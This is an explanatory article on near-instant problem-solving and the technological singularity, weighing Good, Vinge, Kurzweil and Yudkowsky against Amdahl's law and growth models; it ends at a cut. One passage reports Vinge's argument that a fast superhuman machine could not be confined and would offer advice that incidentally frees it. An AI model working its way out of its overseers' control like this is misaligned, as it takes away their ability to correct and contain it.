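# Could problems be solved as soon as they are identified? The idea of near-instant problem-solving and the conditions for it

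## What would it mean to solve a problem as soon as it is identified?

Near-instant problem-solving is the idea that the delay between identifying a problem and solving it could shrink to almost nothing. It comes up mostly in discussions of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes progress too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the singularity. The argument is that solving a problem takes thought, and machines may come to think much faster than people and in much greater numbers, so problems should be solved sooner and sooner. How much sooner depends on what a solution needs besides thought.

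The time to solution is the calendar time from when someone identifies a problem to when a working solution is in use. It includes thinking time, which people or machines spend on reasoning, calculation, design and writing. It also includes fixed time, which faster thinking does not shorten, such as the months a treatment needs to show its effect.

### The strong claim and the weak one

In its strong form, the claim is that sufficient intelligence would make the time needed to solve a problem arbitrarily short, less than a day or even a second. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes and rejects a position of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which superior intelligence builds on itself, solves every scientific, engineering and operational task "almost immediately", and transforms the world within seconds or days. The system he imagines consists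 of millions of copies of a model that surpasses a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even with such a system, he expects that a major project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce, because cells and animals run at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He finds it just as implausible that missing data and social obstacles limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

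In the weak form, the time to solution is too short to matter to the people waiting. How short that is depends on the situation. *Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024) gives figures from the study of how people use software. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly. Up to one second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought, and after about ten seconds their attention drifts. Yet the same users expect to wait about a day for customer service when their question needs a human to answer it. Away from the screen, the acceptable delay usually depends on how fast the problem does harm. A repair that takes a week is effectively instant for a bridge that will weaken over ten years, but too late for a ship that will sink tonight.

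Different evidence would refute each form. If one stage of solving a problem takes a week no matter how intelligent the solver is, the strong form is false for that problem, but the weak form still holds wherever a week is short enough. Success with the weak form also lends little support to the strong one. A program that answers in two seconds is fast enough for its user, but this doesn't show that the delay could be eliminated or that other kinds of problems could also be solved quickly.

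### Where the clock stops

A problem could be called "solved" at any of several stages. Suppose the operators of a town's waterworks find a new contaminant passing through their filters. An answer exists once a chemist, or a program, proposes a material that should trap it. The next stage is checking, which means establishing by reasoning or computation that the proposed answer is right. Calculation may confirm that the pores are small enough and that water will still flow at the pressure the pumps supply. Then comes testing, which means finding out by experiment or observation in the physical world whether the answer works. Engineers run real water through a trial filter for some months to see whether it clogs. The last stage is implementation, when a regulator approves the material, a factory makes it and crews install it.

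A problem could count as solved when an answer exists, when someone has checked it, when someone has tested it, or when it is in use. The chemist may honestly announce a solution as soon as an answer exists, but the town's residents care about when it is in use.

Not every problem passes through all four stages. A mathematical conjecture needs a proof and a check of the proof, but no physical trial or installation. A small correction to a program on one person's computer is nearly as simple. Examples from mathematics and software therefore tend to show the shortest times, and we can infer little from them about the waterworks. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) stresses a related distinction between speeding up one task and shortening the whole project. Much of the disagreement about how fast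 AI solves problems comes from comparing figures for single tasks with figures for whole projects.

Stages after the first also need things that intelligence alone does not supply. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) lists infrastructure and capital as one bottleneck on science, with examples such as telescopes, laboratories and the factories needed to try ideas at scale. It lists verification as another, and includes both peer review and the safety certification of aircraft. Verification is a rather broad category for present purposes. A machine might do much of peer review quickly, since it is largely reading and reasoning, but certifying an aircraft involves flying it.

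### One problem sooner, or more problems at once

Latency is the time it takes to solve one problem, and throughput is the number of problems solved in a given period. If a thousand researchers each work alone for a year and each solves one problem, throughput is a thousand problems a year and latency is one year. Adding another thousand researchers would double throughput but leave latency at one year. The claim that problems could be solved as soon as they are identified is about latency, but much of the evidence people offer for it concerns throughput.

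Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at an estimated half-day each, would have taken about 40 times as long. But if the system ran its 43 groups of 16 one after another around the clock, each group took about four and a half hours. A chemist waiting for one particular result would have had it at most a few hours sooner than by hand.

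Having all thousand researchers work on the same problem instead sometimes helps a great deal. If the solution is one of a thousand candidate materials and each test takes a week, one tester may need up to a thousand weeks, while a thousand testers need only one. Adding more testers can't shorten that week, though, and most problems are harder to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, with each round depending on what they learned in the last. Engineers who only repeat one another's work add almost nothing, because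 two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one.

Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, does not think this limit is permanent. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers try many changes side by side, and better robots could rebuild the factory more quickly. He calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that the tools available at any moment cap the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. He says that hardly anyone has studied how fast that cap rises.

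Faster thinking and more thinkers are easy to confuse because the two gains multiply into a single figure. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, reports interviews with five researchers from AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster than a human. That makes 900 times as much cognitive labour, but the full gain applies only to work that divides perfectly. When every step of reasoning needs the previous one, the extra copies have nothing to do, and thinking time falls by a factor of 30. Forethought concluded from the interviews that even with 900 times the labour, computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back.

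### Amdahl's law

When stages follow one another, their times add up:

total time = t₁/a₁ + t₂/a₂ + … + F

Each t is the time a stage used to take, each a is the acceleration factor for that stage (10x means a tenth of the time), and F is the fixed time. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version with one accelerated term to estimate how much shorter biomedical projects could become.

Now let only one part of the work speed up. A project used to take time T, and thinking made up a share p of it. Thinking becomes a times faster and the rest goes on as before, so the new total is pT/a + (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

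speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/a)

As a grows without limit, p/a approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, under which the stages that are not accelerated limit the speed-up of the whole. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function were infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster.

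The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument without the formula. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data. This work apparently had to be done in sequence, so it could not be split among several processors. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

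The same calculation applies to any project with stages. For example, a hypothetical 100-week project might involve 80 weeks of thinking, with the other 20 spent building a prototype, trying it out, and getting it approved and installed.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking (weeks) | Everything else (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1x |
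| 10x | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6x |
| 100x | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8x |
| 1,000x | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 | just under 5x |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5x |

Suppose a problem takes 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of other work to solve. Making the thinking ten times faster saves 72 weeks, and any further speedup can save at most 8 more. After the tenfold speedup, halving the other work would cut the total to 18 weeks, while making the thinking instantaneous would cut it only to 20.

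The table also shows how two people can honestly disagree about how much this project has sped up. Suppose all the thinking comes first and ends in a finished design. At 10x thinking speed, the design takes 8 weeks instead of 80, so an observer who measures the time to that point reports a tenfold acceleration. An observer who measures the time until the product is in use reports 3.6x. With unlimited thinking speed, the first observer would call the solution instant, while the second would still not consider the problem solved in week 19.

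Amdahl's law is only arithmetic, so any dispute is about its inputs. The weakest input is the assumption that "everything else" stays at 20 weeks. Suppose those weeks consist of four five-week tests, each exposing a fault that the next design corrects. A better designer might get it right by the second test, which would cut the 20 weeks to 10 without making any test faster. If the first design always worked, only one five-week test would remain, and the ceiling would rise from 5x to 20x. Removing that last test would require the people responsible to trust a prediction enough to skip it. Amodei expects something similar, with intelligence at first limited by the other factors but over time getting around many of them, though not physical laws. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. The 20 weeks could also grow. If a laboratory that used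 to receive one design a month now receives fifty, a queue will form and each design will wait longer for its test.

The ceiling on speedup therefore depends on the method used to solve a problem, and changing the method can raise it. This only partly helps the strong claim, because the speedup would still be limited, whether to 20x or 2,000x.

### What instant solution would require

None of the times in the sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if each of them is zero. The weak form requires only that the total be less than the time the people concerned can comfortably wait. Either way, each stage has a condition to meet.

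- Finding an answer: thinking time has to become negligible, through faster reasoning on the single problem and not just through more reasoners. Any finite acceleration leaves something over. At a millionfold speed-up, the 80 weeks of thinking in the example would take about 48 seconds, which is enough for the weak form and not for the strong one. The problem must also be one that a fast computer can finish in reasonable time at all.
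- Checking: establishing that the answer is right must take next to no time, and the people who will rely on the answer must be willing to accept the check.
- Testing: the physical trial must either finish at once or be unnecessary, because a prediction has become good enough to stand in for it.
- Implementation: approval, manufacture, distribution and adoption must follow without delay, or the means of delivering the solution must be in place before anyone needs it.

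We start timing a solution only once someone has identified the problem and described it well enough to recognise a solution. A fault that harms people for thirty years before anyone notices it, and then takes a second to fix, therefore counts as solved in one second.

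## What did Good, Vinge and Kurzweil say about the speed of progress?

The best-known writers on the singularity mostly describe how fast progress as a whole will go. They rarely discuss how long a single problem would take to solve, and later readers have tended to supply an answer themselves. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI, called intelligence the bottleneck on a huge number of problems, including disease and education. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, took Vinge and Kurzweil to mean that greater intelligence would quickly solve our technical problems, an idea he rejects and calls "thinkism". Good, Vinge and Kurzweil themselves differ a good deal in what they wrote about speed.

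### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's recollection is one sentence long and gives no rate, date or cause. Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

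I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied a cause in 1965. His argument for an intelligence explosion has three steps and a conclusion:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and these could presumably do the same in turn.
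4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good doesn't say how long this would take. His premises would hold even if each machine needed fifty years to produce its successor. They also cover only the design of a new machine, which someone still has to build and test.

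The size of each improvement matters too. If every generation gained half as much intelligence as the one before it, the total gain would be less than twice the first, however many generations followed. Robin Hanson, now an economist, raised a related doubt in 1996 on a mailing list for Extropians, who wanted to transform human life through technology. He suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step, and he thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, quoted the objection in a message headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He replied that computers whose speed doubled in ever shorter periods would become fast enough for any task, however quickly its difficulty grew.

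Yudkowsky was more careful later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning roughly how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also says that others had made very little attempt to treat Good's thesis formally. The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical about those returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the prospect of machines quickly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

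A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reports that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially. The post uses this as evidence against Good's argument, since exponentially growing inputs gave only linear improvement in play. But whether the improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. These are Elo ratings, on which a player 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. Each 100 points gained multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, we can't tell from the chess record whether an intelligence explosion would be fast.

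### Vinge's argument from simulation

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote much more directly than Good about the time it takes to solve a problem. In an essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he lists several ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, including computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement of the human brain. He then explains why such an intelligence would speed up progress, starting with evolution.

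Vinge says that animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Selection tests a variation through the survival or death of the animals that carry it, so "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can hold a version of the world in their heads and ask "what if", which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would create a gap as wide as the one between humans and lower animals.

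For example, a population of animals facing cold winters grows thicker fur over many generations, as those with thin fur die younger and leave fewer offspring. A person who is cold can imagine wearing an animal's skin and have a coat within days, without anyone having to freeze to death. Vinge's argument is more relevant to near-instant problem-solving than any general claim about the pace of technology, because it describes a way to shorten the time between a problem and its solution.

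The coat example also assumes that the material and the knowledge already existed. Natural selection had taken a very long time to produce the fur, and the person could imagine its warmth because people had touched fur before. A simulation can replace a trial in the world only if it contains whatever would have decided the trial's outcome, including the rules by which the relevant things behave, the state they start in and the conditions they will meet. Running the real trial requires none of this knowledge, because a branch breaks under too much weight whether or not anyone understands why.

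Someone who has handled wood can judge fairly well whether a log will bear a person's weight before stepping on it. But the same person can't work out whether an unfamiliar berry is poisonous just by thinking about it. Thinking a million times faster would only produce the same guess sooner if the thinker knew nothing about the berry's chemistry. Somebody has to get that information from the world, perhaps by analysing the berry or feeding it to an animal. Thought alone also can't show whether the waterworks' new filter will clog, if that depends on silt and bacteria that nobody has measured.

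Vinge could fairly reply that a better mind gets more out of the same observations. A botanist might recognise the berry's family and know that its members are poisonous. General laws even allow predictions about things no one has tried. Engineers calculated a spacecraft's path to the Moon before anything had flown it, because the laws of motion and gravity were enough to work it out. But the same programme still had to fire its rocket engines on test stands many times, since nobody could calculate well enough how the burning fuel would behave. The time saved by simulation therefore depends on how well people already understand the subject. Vinge claims the advantage over natural selection only for "many problems", and his analogy supports no broader claim about machines.

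### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge did not think speed was the most important thing about a superhuman intelligence. He called a mind that is like a human one but much faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, in a way he admitted is hard to describe. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

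Vinge argues that people could not keep a weakly superhuman machine confined. He compares it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he says, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally set them free.

At the same speed, a million times human, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds of calendar time. If a person needed one minute to answer a question, the machine would wait almost two years of its own time, and for a test that lasts a week it would wait about 19,000 years. It could use the wait to plan for every possible result, but the people outside would still get the result after a week. In terms of Amdahl's law, weak superhumanity speeds up only the thinking, and it would take something like strong superhumanity to raise the limit on the total speedup.

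### What Vinge says about speed

Vinge's language about speed is looser than his argument. He writes of a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and notes that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes taking a matter of hours. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the essay, leaves Bear out. Both versions say that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century. Taken literally, this would be an average acceleration of 10,000x, and a problem that now takes ten years would take about nine hours. But Vinge himself puts "a million years" in quotation marks and offers no calculation, so the phrase is best read as "far sooner than anyone thinks". He says he has only analogies for what happens a month or two, or even a day or two, after the singularity.

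In the longer version, Vinge also daydreamed about a willing slave, a machine with 1,000 times a person's capabilities that could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. Work that would fill a person's whole day would take it a thousandth of a day, leaving the rest free. That is about a minute and a half, which is very fast but not instant. Vinge doubted that such obedient machines would last, since he expected competition to favour more capable, unrestricted ones.

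In one place he recognises that a solution also has to reach the people who need it. Without superhuman intelligence, he writes, accelerating technology would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He doesn't explain how superhuman intelligence would prevent this. Perhaps he thought the new minds would absorb the technology themselves, in which case they could have a solution well before anyone else benefited from it.

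### Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in his abstract that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the day would have been as much as ten billion times too weak.

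As of October 2026, Vinge's window has a little over four years left, though the thirty years given in his abstract ran out in March 2023. Programs now outperform people at many separate intellectual tasks, and people disagree about how close the best of them come to general human ability. The event Vinge described, in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human expectations are no longer any guide, has not happened, so his forecast is still open.

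He also described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement, and nothing would ever "wake up". One measure, processor clock speed, did stop rising rapidly in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. But manufacturers put several processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing, so the sign of failure did not appear in the form he described.

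Another of Vinge's signs was that ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that took decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The lead time covers only how long an idea takes to become familiar, which can be much shorter than the time before anyone uses it.

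### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Vinge, who argued from what minds can do, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from historical trends. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes a feedback loop in which each stage of technology provides the tools for making the next. For example, engineers used early computers to design better chips, then used computers with those chips to design even better ones. Successful technologies also attract money and people, so Kurzweil expects the rate of growth itself to rise. He therefore predicts roughly 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of progress around the year 2000.

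The number follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. After ten decades the rate is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times what it was at the start. Counting every decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its starting rate gives 10,230 years of progress, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800, so Kurzweil's headline figure is at the high end of what his assumption supports. The choice of doubling time matters far more than the counting method. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the smooth calculation would give only about 900 years.

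Twenty thousand years of progress in a hundred years is an average speedup of 200 times. If every problem benefited equally, one that used to take ten years would take about 18 days at the century's average rate, and three or four days at the rate reached in 2100. But the figure measures total progress, so it doesn't determine how long any one problem takes to solve.

His dates come from the same trends. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. The 2005 book defines the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. A reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong lists some of the trends that this kind of forecasting extends into the future, including transistors per chip, internet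 speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

All of these are trends in tools. Cheaper gene sequencing gives doctors more information, but sequencing a patient's genes doesn't cure the patient. The Princeton CITP post makes this point about health. It compares improvement in health to a savings account and contrasts it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An exponential trend in researchers' tools is therefore weak evidence about how soon they will solve a problem.

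### Selected milestones and successive S-curves

Kurzweil also relies on a longer trend, plotting major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, to show that the gaps between them shrink steadily. Critics object that he chose the events. People remember recent history in more detail, so the personal computer and the World Wide Web may count as separate milestones while thousands of years of stone tools count as one. Anyone who picks events this way will find acceleration leading up to their own time, as a historian could have done in 1900.

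Kurzweil answered with a chart that combined fifteen lists of key events from different sources and showed a similar trend. The chart is a good reply to the charge that he picked milestones to suit himself. It does less to address the bias towards recent events, because the people who made the lists all lived at about the same time and had the same reasons to find recent events important.

A second objection is that improvement in a single technology tends to follow an S-curve, which accelerates at first and then levels off. The Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* attributes this observation to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, and lists the forecaster Theodore Modis and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen among those who dispute the singularity's plausibility. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but replies that another S-curve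 begins when one flattens and that the series as a whole keeps accelerating. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits.

A blog post, *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), describes this expectation as faith. Its author thought that transistors might stop shrinking altogether between 2020 and 2025, once their features reached about 7 nanometres, and that believers were counting on new materials such as graphene or on quantum computing to replace silicon. The forecast did badly, at least on timing, because manufacturers went on to sell chips from generations labelled 5 and 3 nanometres. These labels no longer measure any part of the transistor, but manufacturers made the advances mostly by refining silicon, without any of the proposed replacements.

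So computing has matched Kurzweil's forecasts better than many of his critics expected, but in other fields a new technology has not always taken over when the old one stopped improving. Airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Supersonic passenger aircraft were the obvious next step, but airlines retired the last of them in 2003 because they were too expensive to run. The succession of five computing methods is impressive evidence about computing, but it gives much less reason to expect a new technology to arrive on time for batteries, vaccines or anything else that a particular solution needs.

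### Yudkowsky on what makes a problem hard

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* goes further than Vinge or Kurzweil. He claims that problems are hard only for a given level of intelligence. In his view, a small increase in intelligence would make some seemingly impossible problems obvious, and a large enough increase would make all of them obvious. If this is true, a sufficiently intelligent thinker would need hardly any thinking time.

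The claim has some support in ordinary life. An adult sees at once that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't make more of it, while a young child may not. Adults can also differ greatly from one another. Yudkowsky later recalled a colleague who proved in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. The essay's quotations, as Yudkowsky lists them in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, include a remark by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven about characters cleverer than their authors. Such a character may solve in moments a puzzle that the writer has already spent months working out, but Niven adds that the writer is in trouble if the character turns out to be wrong.

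Part of the claim is true by definition. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message from December 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) quotes the essay's definition of intelligence: "Smartness is the measure of what you see as obvious". The definition also covers what one can see as obvious in retrospect, invent and comprehend. A smarter mind therefore finds more things obvious by definition. The substantive claims are that minds can keep getting smarter for as long as it takes, and that every problem can eventually be solved. The correspondent Yudkowsky was answering doubted the first of these. He suggested that intelligence might level off somewhere, and that extending the curve upwards from cases of damage would not reveal this.

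The second claim has simple counterexamples. The number of fish in a lake isn't obvious to anyone who has no information about the lake, and a brilliant person can't guess a randomly chosen twenty-digit code any better than a dull one. These problems, like that of the berry, are hard because the solver lacks a necessary fact, and insight can't make up for that. The claim works best where the solver already has all the necessary information and only lacks a way of putting it together, as with his colleague's proof.

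One of Yudkowsky's own examples uses reasoning in place of an experiment. In the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, surgery makes a man called Charlie a genius, and he is surprised when the operation fails in the laboratory animal that had it before him. Yudkowsky thinks Charlie should have foreseen this, because if a simple operation could raise intelligence without any drawback, the same change would long since have arisen as a natural mutation. The reasoning works because natural selection had in effect already run the experiment.

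### Who expected instant solutions?

Ulam's report and Good's argument imply only that progress will accelerate, and Good gives no rate. Vinge expects progress to be faster than in any earlier technical revolution, but the shortest time he mentions, a matter of hours, comes from Bear. Kurzweil says explicitly in his 2005 book that growth rates will remain finite, though so high that the change will look like a rupture to people living now.

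Yudkowsky was the exception in 1996, when he wrote that computing power "goes to infinity" four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, which copies the essay's opening, gives 2021 as the year computers match the brain. Together with his view of difficulty, this amounts to instant answers to every problem. Yet his announcement of the essay, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), summarised it as showing the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and the futility of discussing life after the singularity. That is hard to reconcile with knowing in advance that such beings would find every problem obvious. He later dropped the argument from processor speed and wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

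Even his 1996 position covers only finding answers. To conclude that solutions would also be put into use instantly, a reader has to assume that a lack of intelligence is the only thing that ever delays them, which is a much stronger version of Salamon's claim that intelligence is the bottleneck.

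## Can accelerating progress bring solution times down to zero?

Suppose a lack of intelligence were the only thing that delays solutions. Each problem would then need a fixed amount of work, W, and its solvers would work at a speed, v, that rises over the years as machines improve. At a constant speed, solving a problem takes a time of W/v. Whether that time can reach zero depends on how v grows.

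### Exponential growth

Under exponential growth, speed doubles at regular intervals. A problem that takes ten years today would take about 3.6 days after ten doublings, five minutes after twenty, and less than a second after 29. But half of a positive number is still positive, so the time never reaches zero. Exponential growth can therefore satisfy the weak claim but not the strong one.

Solvers also benefit from improvements that arrive while they are working. If speed doubles every two years, someone who starts a ten-year problem today will finish in about 4.3 years, having done most of the work after the first doubling. Solution times are therefore shorter than W/v but still not zero, and physical limits on computing would presumably end the doublings eventually.

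### Hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth does reach zero, at least on paper. Its simplest formula is

v = C / (t* − t)

where t is the present date, t* is some fixed date in the future and C is a constant. As t approaches t*, the number under the line shrinks towards zero and the speed grows without limit. Adding up the work done from the start of a problem until it reaches W gives

time to solve = (t* − t)(1 − e^(−W/C)).

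The second bracket depends only on the size of the problem, so each problem takes a fixed fraction of the time remaining before t*. If the fraction is a quarter, a problem takes 10 years to solve when work starts 40 years before t*, three months when it starts one year before, and six hours when it starts one day before. The solution time falls linearly as the starting date approaches t*, reaching zero at t*.

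A problem that needs ten times as much work takes about 94 percent of the time left before t*, which is almost 38 years when 40 years are left and a little over 11 months when one year is left. The fraction is less than one for a problem of any size, so anyone who starts before t* will finish before t*.

The table compares hyperbolic and exponential growth for the first problem. Both start at the same speed and with the same growth rate, 2.5 percent a year.

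| Years from now | Time to solve, hyperbolic growth | Time to solve, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 10.1 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 20 | 5 years | 6.4 years |
| 30 | 2.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 39 | 3 months | 4.1 years |
| 40 | zero | 4 years |

After ten years the two columns differ by only about seven months. Real records of progress are much too noisy to show a gap that small, so someone living in the first decade could not tell which curve they were on. But the curves lead to very different futures. After a century of exponential growth, the problem would still take about eleven months to solve.

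The zero in the last row needs some caution because the formula gives an infinite speed at t* and a meaningless negative speed the day after. Engineers who get an infinity from a formula usually conclude that it leaves out something that has become important. Fixed time is an obvious candidate here. If the solution needs a two-week test, every solution time in the table grows by two weeks, including the last.

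### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction, that computing power would go to infinity four years after machines reached human equivalence, comes from a series that shrinks in the same way. Human researchers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose machines as able as those researchers take over the work. After two years they have doubled their own speed, so the next doubling, which needs another two years' worth of thinking, takes them only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

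2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the same as hyperbolic growth that reaches infinite speed in four years, because in hyperbolic growth speed doubles each time half of the remaining time passes.

Progress can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity on any date, even if each round is shorter than the last. If each round takes two years divided by its number, the first takes two years, the second one year and the third two-thirds of a year. The thousandth round takes less than 18 hours, but the first thousand together take about 15 years, and the total grows without limit as more rounds are added.

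The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs m times as much as the one before, it takes m/2 times as long, because the researchers are working twice as fast.

- If m is 1, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and add up to 4 years.
- If m is 1.5, they take 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months and so on, and add up to 8 years.
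- If m is 2, every round takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If m is 3, they take 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on. Progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

Solution times can reach zero by a finite date only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. In most industries, ideas have quickly become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

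Even if m stays low, solution times can fall to zero only if each round consists entirely of thinking. If a round also requires manufacturing new chips or training a new model, and this takes at least a month, the rounds stop shrinking at about a month and the hyperbola turns back into an exponential. With speed doubling every month, a ten-year problem would still take less than a second within two and a half years, but the time would never reach zero.

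### The population formula that reaches infinity in 2026

Hyperbolic growth has at least one famous historical example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a scientist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, covering nearly two thousand years up to 1958. Their reasoning was that people, unlike most animals, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may become better at supporting itself and grow faster as a result. The best fit was

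population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the formula for v above. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. The year 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, when the formula makes the population infinite.

Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. He was using the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth, and he and his colleagues wanted societies to control birth rates. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

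Sources seem to disagree about when growth stopped being hyperbolic. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* puts the change in the early 1970s. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* finds that newer data diverge from the curve around 2000.

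These dates are consistent because the growth rate departed from the formula long before the size of the population did. The growth rate peaked at around 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising, to about 2.7 percent by 1990. But the population had been slightly ahead of the curve, so its size stayed close to the formula's prediction for two decades after the process that produced the curve had stopped. Anyone who checked only the total in 1994 would have thought the formula was still working well.

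Population growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell in much of the world as people became richer and better educated. Shortages of food or land mattered less, although *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the change as a break in a loop in which more people produced more technology and better technology supported more people. The loop broke when greater wealth stopped producing more people. He suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers, since a company can add AI researchers by buying chips instead of waiting for children to grow up.

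### When would economic growth reach infinity?

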